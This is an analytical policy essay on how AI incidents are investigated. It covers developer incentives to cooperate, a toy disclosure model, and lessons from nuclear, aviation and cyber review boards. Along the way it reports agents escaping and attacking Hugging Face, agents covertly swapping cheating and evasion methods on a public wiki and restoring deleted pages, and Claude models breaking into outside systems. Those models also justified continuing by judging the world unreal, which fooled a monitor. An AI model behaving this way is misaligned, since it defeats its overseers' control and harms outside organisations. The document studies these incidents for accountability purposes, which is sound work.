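In the United States, the FTC, a state body, roughly has the power to get evidence, and METR, a non-profit, has the knowledge to read it. The British institute is also a state body, but it has technical knowledge and works by agreement with developers. American authorities' power to get evidence is patchy. IAPS judged that state laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois, were unlikely to compel answers about the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission has stronger powers and can bring in the technical knowledge it lacks.

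The non-profits' knowledge has gaps too. METR and Redwood are good at studying how models reason and behave, but tracing an intruder through computer systems requires different skills, and METR was still advertising for a specialist in that work after publishing its report. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists CrowdStrike, a commercial security company, among the advisers who checked its key findings.

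METR's knowledge of AI developers' internal work also depends on the developers' consent. In a later study, it spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The blogger Zvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow this down, along with some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions. The researchers could not share this material with the public. If developers stopped giving METR access, its staff would still know how to read a transcript, but their understanding of training methods would soon be out of date.

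A board with subpoena power could still fail to get an important document, as the NTSB did for years with Boeing's study of fuel-tank heating. A lawyer who asks an AI developer for "all records of the incident" may receive millions of log entries but no record of the training rewards that shaped the agents' behavior. Someone who has trained models would know to ask for the reward records too.

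## Why a developer would or would not cooperate

A developer that opens its files to outside investigators shows them material that its competitors, investors and opposing lawyers would like to see. No law forced OpenAI to do this after the attack on Hugging Face, and none forced Anthropic to agree in September 2026 to an outside inquiry into break-ins by its models. Each company presumably expected the benefits of an inquiry to outweigh the drawbacks, but a developer could decide otherwise after a different incident.

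### What a developer gains

The most obvious gain from cooperating is credibility. If a developer announces that an incident was minor, outsiders have little reason to believe it until somebody else has looked at the transcripts. Publishing everything is not a good alternative. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information would help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

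Cooperating can also help a developer find incidents it had missed, sometimes before the investigators start work. In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff came across a set that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Without the METR inquiry, the company might have continued to believe that its July search had found every break-in.

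Cooperating voluntarily may also make legislators less eager to require cooperation. In September the leading American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. It is hard to prove that any of them signed to avoid a law, and OpenAI has asked California to make its AI law stricter. But even a company that wants regulation will usually want a say in its details, and one that has already been through an outside investigation can offer the terms it agreed to as a model.

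### What it risks

Models often misbehave because of how the developer trained them, and competitors want to know about that training more than anything else. In October 2026, The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals. One person familiar with the talks said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR would find it hard to operate under the second restriction because it has a few dozen staff and works at several developers.

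Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this kind of secrecy after the company redacted much of METR's November report on how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders cannot judge it without seeing the details.

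Lawsuits are another risk. The federal law that keeps NTSB reports out of damages suits does not cover a report by a non-profit. Even if a judge excluded METR's report, a claimant's lawyers could use it to decide whom to question and which documents to demand. A company that voluntarily shows legal advice to an outsider may also lose the right to keep that advice out of court. This probably helps explain why Anthropic withholds legally privileged information from METR, even in an arrangement that otherwise gives METR's staff much the same access as employees.

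A public share sale gives a developer reasons both to disclose an incident and to hide it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in November 2026, in what could be the largest such sale ever. An alarming report just before the sale could lower the share price, but if the company hid an incident and buyers found out afterwards, they might sue.

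Giving investigators access also takes staff time. The people who know where the records are will often be busy containing the incident. OpenAI gave this kind of reason when it at first declined to assemble fuller records for METR and Redwood.

### A simple model

A small model can show how these reasons interact. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that nobody outside the company knows about, and has to decide whether to invite investigators. Costs and benefits are in millions of dollars:

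- *s* is the cost to the developer if all the facts became public, including lost secrets, lawsuits and a lower share price.
- *d* is the share of that cost it bears under the terms it agrees with the investigators, which may let it keep some facts private.
- *k* is the cost of giving access, mainly in staff time.
- *r* is the credit it gets for openness.
- *q* is the chance that the facts emerge anyway if it stays silent.
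- *h* is the extra cost of having hidden them.

Inviting investigators costs *ds + k − r*. Staying silent costs nothing if the secret holds and *s + h* if it doesn't, so on average it costs *q(s + h)*. The developer invites investigators when

*ds + k − r < q(s + h)*.

If *d* is greater than *q*, this is true only for incidents below a certain size:

*s < (qh + r − k) / (d − q)*.

If *d* = 0.8, *q* = 0.3, *h* = 50, *r* = 20 and *k* = 10, the limit is $50 million. When *s* = 20, inviting investigators costs the developer $6 million and staying silent costs $21 million on average, so it invites them. When *s* = 200, inviting them costs $150 million and staying silent costs $75 million, so it stays silent. Each extra dollar of *s* adds 80 cents to the cost of openness but only 30 cents to the expected cost of silence. The credit for openness doesn't grow with the incident, so it is no longer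 enough once *s* exceeds $50 million.

| Change | *d* | *q* | *h* | Limit on *s* ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.8 | 0.3 | 50 | 50 |
| Facts more likely to emerge | 0.8 | 0.7 | 50 | 450 |
| More redaction | 0.4 | 0.3 | 50 | 250 |
| Concealment more costly | 0.8 | 0.3 | 150 | 110 |

Raising the chance of discovery has the largest effect in this example. Once *q* is at least as high as *d*, the limit disappears and the developer invites investigators however bad the incident is. (This assumes that *qh + r* is greater than *k*, as it is here.)

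More redaction also raises the limit, but the public learns less. If *d* roughly measures the share of damaging facts that come out, halving it means the public learns 40 per cent of those facts instead of 80 per cent for small incidents that the developer would have opened anyway. For incidents with *s* between 50 and 250, the public now learns 40 per cent for certain instead of having a 30 per cent chance of learning everything. This modest improvement may not be worth the loss on smaller incidents, which are probably much more common. An investigation might still be better than a leak for learning causes, since leaked facts don't come with an analysis.

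A fixed penalty for concealment does little unless it is large. California's maximum fine for an unreported incident is $1 million, and adding that to *h* would raise the limit from $50 million to $50.6 million. A penalty that grew with the size of the incident would work better. If *h* were always twice *s*, the developer in this example would invite investigators whatever the value of *s*.

The model leaves out a good deal. In particular, it uses the same *q* for every incident, although in practice a disaster that shuts down a hospital is much harder to hide than an agent that reads a few files it shouldn't. The model therefore shows only that, among incidents that are equally easy to hide, the developer has the most reason to keep investigators away from the worst. Those are also the incidents from which other developers and the public could learn the most.

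### What outsiders can infer from silence

According to a well-known argument in economics, hiding bad news should not work at all. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981, about sellers who know more than their customers about the quality of what they sell. Suppose ten AI developers have each had one incident, one at each severity from 1 to 10. Everyone knows this, but only each developer knows the severity of its own incident. If all of them stay silent, outsiders will assume an average severity of 5.5, so the developers with severities from 1 to 5 would do better to reveal them. Outsiders then know that the silent developers have severities from 6 to 10, with an average of 8, so those with 6 and 7 also reveal theirs. This continues until only the developer with the worst incident is silent, and outsiders can infer that its severity is 10.

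On this argument, nobody would need to compel disclosure, because outsiders would assume the worst about a developer that stayed silent. But this depends on the strong assumptions that disclosure places little burden on the developer, that outsiders can verify it, and that they know there is something to disclose. Investigators with access to transcripts help with verification, which is one reason an honest developer might want them.

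In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that when investors cannot tell whether a company's manager has received any information, a manager with bad news can keep quiet and look the same as one with no news. Suppose there are a hundred developers, and ten of them have each had a secret incident that would cost $100 million if it came out. Outsiders who know these proportions, but not which developers are affected, will mark down every silent company by $10 million. A developer with a secret incident therefore loses $10 million by staying silent and $100 million by speaking. The other ninety would like to show that they have nothing to hide, but have no easy way to do so.

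AI incidents look much more like Dye's case. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, so for about seven months it was silent because it didn't know. Another company's silence over the same period could have meant that it had nothing to report, that it hadn't looked, or that it had found something and kept quiet. This gives a developer a reason not to look too closely, since it never faces the awkward decision of whether to report an incident it hasn't found.

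The difference between the two cases also shows why a notice of redactions is useful. If readers know that the developer removed something important from a report, they can ask the developer to explain it or assume the worst. If the developer could delete both the passage and any mention of the deletion, readers would be in Dye's position. METR's reports generally include such a notice. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it entirely, and that it redacted nothing.

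### OpenAI's disclosures

OpenAI had little chance of keeping the Hugging Face attack secret because the victim had already announced it, so *q* was close to 1 for the fact of the attack. OpenAI could more easily have kept the agents' reasoning secret, because only it had the transcripts. It deserves some credit for showing them to METR and Redwood, even on restrictive terms.

A less well-known case is a better test of whether a developer would cooperate. Starting in late May 2026, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They used it as a message board to swap ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backup pages, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. At Black Hat, OpenAI had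 mentioned unauthorised message boards, but it had not publicly identified the wiki.

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Around half of the usernames seemed to refer to OpenAI. Reuters published the story on 4 September, reporting that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. The company acknowledged the misuse the next day. In a statement quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026), it said that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour.

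La Nación's *Agentes de IA de OpenAI secuestraron un sitio web alemán* reports that, according to four people who spoke to Reuters, some OpenAI researchers wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The company also said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that attack. Even if OpenAI is right about its lawyers, the model treats a company as one decision-maker when it is many people with different jobs. A researcher who wants to fix the AI model gets most of the benefit of an investigation, while a lawyer has to deal with any lawsuits that follow.

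Keeping quiet went badly for OpenAI. It either underestimated the chance that somebody would notice thousands of messages on a public website or decided to take the risk. It got no credit for openness, and the story broke the day after it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, which it was advertising as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that the company's acknowledgement had renewed questions about its transparency.

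The public learned less than it would have with OpenAI's cooperation. Von Arx and her colleagues had only what the agents had written on the wiki, and they said the agents' private reasoning would probably reveal much more about the agents' motives. But the researchers had no obligations to OpenAI. When the company asked to see the report before publication, both they and Reuters refused.

OpenAI also took time to report an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It learned of the incident in August and told the government on 10 September, at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks later. It may have spent some of that time working out what had happened. The report came five days after OpenAI had promised more transparency about the wiki. We cannot tell from the timing alone whether embarrassment over the wiki made OpenAI report sooner, but a company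 has good reason to raise its estimate of *q* for the next secret when outsiders have just uncovered one.

### Anthropic's invitation to METR

Anthropic's behaviour is harder to explain with the model. When the company announced its three break-ins on 30 July, it had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It could perhaps have kept all three secret for a long time.

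However, the chance of discovery was higher than the victims' ignorance suggests. The same outside partner, Irregular, had supplied all the tests, helped with the review and was conducting its own investigation. In one case an AI model had uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems had installed it, so there was evidence outside Anthropic's control. Two weeks after the Hugging Face announcement, journalists and researchers were also looking for similar cases. Anthropic could expect some credit for coming forward, and its incidents looked small next to an attack by 700 agents. Some people at Anthropic may also have thought the victims had a right to know, though the decision model has no separate term for conscience.

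Anthropic went further on 31 August, five days after OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports on Hugging Face, when it said it was planning an independent review with METR. The agreement it announced on 9 September was more generous than OpenAI's on several points that critics had attacked. METR would have eight weeks, compared with two days in OpenAI's original plan. It could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees could share confidential information with its staff. The two sides could agree to extend the inquiry, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. If developers compete on openness, the second one to invite investigators may have to offer better terms to get the same credit.

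Eight weeks from the announcement ended in early November, but as of 23 November, METR's *Updates* page listed no report on the four incidents. METR published a report on the pace of Anthropic's research on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that it was separate from the incident inquiry. The two sides may have extended the inquiry, or the report may have been under review. Because Anthropic announced the inquiry publicly, people at least know that a report is due and can ask where it is.

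In the meantime the fullest account comes from Anthropic, and parts of it are unflattering. In July the company described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but in September it withdrew that interpretation. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the malicious package, from points partway through the incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing its task. The company also found that one set of its new monitors would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the events as unreal. It published the full transcript so that others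 could study it.

This change of view matters because the model assumes that the developer knows *s* when it decides. On 30 July Anthropic thought it was disclosing a configuration mistake with some worrying consequences. Six weeks later it was describing serious misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers intended. A developer that decides before it understands an incident may agree to an investigation it would have refused later, or refuse one because it fears something worse than what happened.

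METR still has plenty to check. Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning in Claude's training and found no single root cause. It believes that the behaviour is unlikely to appear in ordinary use and that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done. Both conclusions are reassuring, but Anthropic has the most to gain from them, so outside confirmation would be very valuable, including to Anthropic.

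### Other developers

Google confirmed an incident after press coverage, when a denial would have been risky and silence would have looked bad. Meta disclosed an escape soon after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed theirs, when it had less to lose because readers would see one more case in an industry-wide problem. xAI could not hide Grok's "white genocide" answers because they were public, but only xAI could explain why the chatbot had written them.

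These are cases of disclosure, which burdens a developer much less than an investigation does. A company can confirm in two sentences that an agent escaped and still keep its transcripts private. Refusals to give investigators access are harder to study, because a developer has no reason to announce that it turned down a request, and a non-profit that hopes for access next time may not want to announce it either.

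Developers have been more willing to cooperate with studies that aren't about a single incident. For example, four of them gave METR access to internal models for its Frontier Risk Report. A study of several companies is less likely to single out any of them, and it doesn't start from an event that a claimant's lawyer might already be asking about. In the model, *s* is lower and the credit is much the same.

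### Making secrets harder to keep

A developer's decision to cooperate depends heavily on the chance of discovery, so anything that makes secrets harder to keep should make developers more willing to cooperate. The wiki researchers made secrets harder to keep by searching the open internet. Anyone can do the same without a developer's consent by watching public websites for traces of agents, but this works only for agents that leave traces in public.

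Notifying victims also makes an incident harder to keep secret. In October 2026 Anthropic published further cases in which Claude models had acted on other organisations' systems in ways nobody had intended. One had used a police web form to send a false tip about a murder, and others had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, the Philadelphia police made the false tip public in a press release. The Trump administration told AI companies to notify organisations that their models had affected. Any organisation they notify can go to the press, though Anthropic withheld the names of several government bodies at their request.

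A developer can also give up some control over what is disclosed before it knows what there will be to disclose. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the company cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices, although it can require narrowly defined redactions. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions.

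In the model, a developer might agree in advance to an investigation that it would later refuse. Suppose that nine in ten incidents have *s* = 20 and the tenth has *s* = 200. The average is 38, which is below the limit of 50 in the original example, so the developer gains on average by agreeing to open all of them to investigators. But if it waited until the $200 million incident had happened, it would keep investigators out. An agreement signed in advance could therefore open the cases that a developer would otherwise be most likely to hide, as long as the developer can't easily withdraw when one occurs.

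None of this helps much with an incident that has no outside victim, leaves no public trace and happens where no evaluator is working. OpenAI had an incident close to this in July, when agents gained the ability to alter the records on their message board. Outsiders know about it because OpenAI had already invited researchers to study a different attack.

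## Cooperation without compulsion in other industries

If an AI developer can decide after each incident whether to admit investigators, it can refuse when it has the most to hide. American nuclear operators have the same incentive to refuse, but since 1979 they have opened their plants to inspectors who have no legal power over them. Pilots voluntarily send NASA tens of thousands of reports a year, many about their own mistakes. Microsoft answered questions from a government board that had no power to compel answers, and the board later condemned the company's security.

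### How INPO evaluates a plant

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" as well as obey the government's rules. Two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Another presidential commission, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill. Its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how INPO worked at the time.

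INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and up to two more writing and reviewing their findings. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined how the plant trained its staff and corrected its mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because it thought they encouraged people to tick boxes.

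Besides these audit visits, INPO runs a programme on incidents. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how INPO reviews events at all the plants, picks out the significant ones, and warns every operator that might have the same problem. In February 1990, for example, INPO sent a warning about a type of relief valve that some plants had set wrongly, a mistake that could disable a safety system. AI developers have no comparable routine for sharing lessons from their incidents.

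### Chief executives, insurers and the regulator

INPO cannot fine a utility or revoke its licence. It grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and once a year its president reveals the grades to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting. Around 2010, about 40 per cent of plants got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or a 4. The chief executive of a plant graded 4 had to explain at the meeting what had gone wrong. A plant graded 5 had to shut down, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that he was always clear about what was going on at his company's two nuclear units, but less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

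The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own, charges less to insure plants with high grades. It requires a utility that leaves INPO to show that it has equally good oversight elsewhere, which no utility had tried to do by 2011.

The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can close a plant, and INPO's best-known success depended on that power. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO pressed the company in private for more than two years, through letters, more inspections and meetings with its officials, but employees kept sleeping on the job, and the NRC had to order the plant to shut in 1987. When the company proposed a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned it,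 and several top executives lost their jobs. *Changing Business as Usual* treats this case as the moment when the industry learned that INPO had clout.

### What confidentiality buys and costs

INPO keeps its evaluations from the public. Under rules the NRC revised in 1990, NRC inspectors had to read them at the plant but could not take copies or base regulatory action on them. INPO told GAO that publication would make staff less candid and put utilities on the defensive, so they would aim for the legal minimum instead of excellence. The Department of Commerce had made a similar argument about pilots before Congress required it to publish the causes of air crashes.

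INPO's secrecy is easier to accept because utilities must separately report significant events to the NRC, which publishes the reports. The public can learn that a plant lost power, even if it never sees INPO's analysis of why. A confidential scheme for AI in California would lack such a public record because the state exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law.

Even in nuclear power, confidentiality can keep safety information from the public. GAO found about a dozen cases over two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a public notice about a possible safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case involved the relief valves. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless.

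A voluntary scheme may also lead a regulator to do less. In 1982 the NRC cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work, although in 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans to reduce inspections by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. INPO helped to build that culture while the NRC was doing more inspections.

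INPO's contribution to safer plants is hard to measure. Emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation fell substantially after the 1980s, but every utility belonged to INPO, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, lists INPO as one cause of improvement alongside a strong regulator and the utilities' own efforts. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces nuclear safety culture back to the protesters who learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants. INPO's head of industry strategy, Jeff Place, gave the utilities "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants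 without enough rigour and has asked whether a body the industry funds can judge it impartially.

### Hostages of each other

Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* gives the best-known explanation of why utilities accepted all this. After Three Mile Island, operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the industry, so each had an interest in how the others ran their reactors. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* also attributes INPO's founding partly to the recognition that what one utility did affected them all.

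Rees found that people in the industry remembered each utility before the accident as an "island unto itself", so the utilities' cohesion came from the crisis and from INPO. Today's rivalry between AI developers therefore does not by itself rule out an institution like INPO later.

The law also made utilities share the consequences of each other's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every licensed operator has to help pay for it. The blogger aashishreddy, writing about insurance for AI, argues that this gave each operator a financial stake in the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also made the owners of other reactors from the same manufacturer shut them down for modifications, so a utility could lose months of revenue because of a mistake in another state. American AI developers have no joint liability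 of this kind, and no federal agency can order Google to switch off a model because one of OpenAI's has failed.

Shared fate is also weakening in nuclear power. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a federal programme for new types of reactor, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Most of the newcomers have never built a reactor. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully, and two others left open the possibility of joining. Older members can see a financial benefit from membership. Place estimates that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a plant that avoids shutdowns is more profitable as well as safer. A start-up without an operating plant cannot yet make these savings, so it sees mainly the burden of membership.

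AI developers have a commercial reason to investigate ordinary failures, because customers will not pay for an agent that deletes their files. They have less reason to investigate an agent that gets excellent results by breaking a rule without the customer noticing.

### A public board that had to ask

The Cyber Safety Review Board was part of the US Department of Homeland Security. It began work in February 2022, following an executive order by President Biden, and had 20 members from government and private companies, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board*.

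Its first report, in July 2022, dealt with a flaw in Log4j, free software that a vast number of programs use to keep logs. Nearly 80 organisations and individuals helped. They had little reason to refuse, because volunteers maintained the software and companies revealed no important secrets by describing how they had patched their systems.

The inquiry into Microsoft was a harder test of voluntary cooperation. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, and read the messages of senior American officials. Microsoft gave the board briefings and written answers. The board's report, published in April 2024, still concluded that the intrusion had been preventable. It also criticised the company's security culture, as an article on the legal site Lawfare recounts.

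The board also got Microsoft to correct a September 2023 post that gave a theory of how the hackers obtained the digital key they used. Microsoft later realised that it had no evidence for an important part of the theory, but it did not amend the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Nobody established how the hackers really got the key. A subpoena might have brought the correction sooner, but Microsoft would still have been unable to explain how they got it.

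Microsoft had good reasons to cooperate. The victims of the intrusion included the State Department, which had discovered it from its own logs, so the board could have published a damaging report without the company's help. The government was also a very large customer. AI developers sell to the government too, and agencies could make cooperation with investigators a condition of their contracts. But when an AI agent misbehaves inside a developer's own systems, no government department has its own logs of the incident.

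Critics worried that board members from industry might go easy on customers or be too hard on competitors. Vasquez (2025) describes the board as a non-partisan body of "industry insiders", and Gizmodo gives the example of Chris Krebs, an executive at the security company SentinelOne. Heather Adkins, a Google executive and the board's deputy chair, recused herself from the Microsoft inquiry over this kind of conflict. Recusal deals with obvious conflicts, but in a field with few experts it can also remove the people who know the most. The Microsoft report makes it hard to argue that the board was simply soft on big companies, but the board might not have been as severe with a company that had no rivals among the board's members.

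MeriTalk also reports criticism of how the board chose its cases. Biden had ordered it to start with the SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian hackers entered federal agencies' networks through a software update. The board reviewed Log4j instead and never published a review of SolarWinds. It might have been able to justify that choice, but it had no fixed criteria that outsiders could check.

In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board. The reason given in the memo, quoted in The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*, was "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking group that had entered the networks of at least nine telecommunications companies, and never finished. A department official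 said in February 2025 that the board would return "at the right time", and four Democratic senators asked for its return in May. The administration kept the executive order that had created the board but had named no new members when Lawfare's article appeared. The ROOT CAUSE Act of November 2026 would establish a successor by statute, making it harder to abolish, though an administration could still leave the seats empty.

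### Pilots and the space agency

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no established way to warn pilots at other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which understood aviation and had no power to punish pilots, took over the reports, and it has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

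A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude can send NASA an account of what happened and why. Analysts with experience in flying or air traffic control read it and may call her with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details and return the part of the form with her name on it, so NASA keeps no record of who she is.

The returned slip is date-stamped, so she has proof that she reported. If the FAA learns of her mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she reported within ten days. This immunity covers only unintentional mistakes. It does not apply if there was a crime or an accident, if the event casts doubt on her competence, or if the FAA has found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. FAA rules also prevent the agency from using the report itself against her, unless it concerns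 an accident or a crime.

NASA typically receives around 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. It sends out alerts about urgent hazards and puts many of the reports, without names, in a public, searchable database. Unlike INPO, it can protect the people who report to it while publishing much of what they say.

The reports cannot show how common a hazard is. If the number of reports about pilots lining up with the wrong runway rises from 200 to 400, the mistake may have become twice as common, or pilots may have become twice as willing to report it. NASA does not usually check the accounts against radar or flight recorders, and once it has removed the pilot's name, nobody can ask the pilot more questions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found similar problems in healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that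 analysts could not compare. Investigators can still use such reports to decide where to look.

Employees of AI developers might use a scheme like this. An engineer who saw agents leaving one another messages could report it before the agents attacked anyone. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could perhaps receive the reports, since it has technical staff and does not punish developers.

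However, immunity is valuable only to someone who faces a penalty. Unlike pilots, who are licensed by the FAA, AI engineers need no license, and California's fines fall on the company. An engineer has more to fear from her employer, and a regulator's promise of immunity does not bind the employer. Anonymity would help her more, but it works in aviation because many thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft into the same airports. A report of 1,200 agents trading messages through a software store could have come from only one company, and perhaps only a few dozen of its staff would have known enough to write it.

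### Whether AI developers share a fate

Frontier developers share a reputation to some extent. The FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and Anthropic searched its own transcripts after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped. A disaster caused by one company's model could lead governments to restrict everyone's. On this view the developers are already hostages of each other, and because they are few, they should find it easier to organise than dozens of utilities did. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry-led schemes can help make frontier AI safer.

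But most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so a company in Michigan lost no customers when one in Georgia learned to run its reactors better. AI developers sell to the same customers all over the world, so an incident at one may bring business to another. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies invest too little in the safety of the whole field because each bears the cost of its own investment while everyone benefits a little. Felstead (2025) writes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that developers may avoid even useful cooperation for fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

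Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than competition. INPO survived when several states opened their electricity markets to competition from the 1990s, although it was well established by then. But utilities mostly bought their reactors from the same few manufacturers, and knowing how a rival maintained its valves did not help a utility win that rival's customers. An AI developer's training methods, by contrast, are much of what makes its product better than a competitor's. A federal official warned the Deepwater Horizon commission of a similar problem with oil companies, whose drilling technology varied more than reactors did. If an AI body copied INPO's teams, which borrow a third of their members from other companies for a single visit, Google's engineers would have access to OpenAI's training records.

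Some lessons reveal much less about a developer's methods. For example, any developer could check whether its agents can leave one another messages in shared software without learning how OpenAI had trained the agents that did so. Rivals could probably share findings about test environments, stolen credentials and monitoring on INPO's terms. They would find it much harder to share which training rewards had taught an agent to cheat, and an outside investigator they all trusted might have to examine that question.

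Developers would also need some background pressure to take part. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how American financial regulators let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme in 2004. The regulators' chairman declared it a failure four years later, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, draws on nuclear power and aviation again, this time to argue for a legal duty to report AI incidents within 24 hours and for government access to the systems involved. Ortega also co-wrote the paper on voluntary schemes, and the two positions are compatible, since nuclear operators are subject to both voluntary schemes and legal requirements.

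The developers already have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates some of their work on managing risk. According to another Lawfare article, the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. INPO doesn't have legal authority either, but a utility that left it could soon have trouble insuring its reactors. Elon Musk's xAI is the only major developer outside the Forum, according to the same article, and it has continued to train and sell its models.

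## Who pays, appoints and edits

INPO was hard on Philadelphia Electric even though utilities fund it. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not depend on Microsoft for money, but a new administration could dismiss all its members. An investigator that takes no money from companies can still depend on politicians' goodwill. It helps to consider separately who funds an investigator, who appoints and dismisses its leaders, who chooses its cases, who controls its access to evidence, who can change its reports, and where its staff have worked or hope to work.

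### Money

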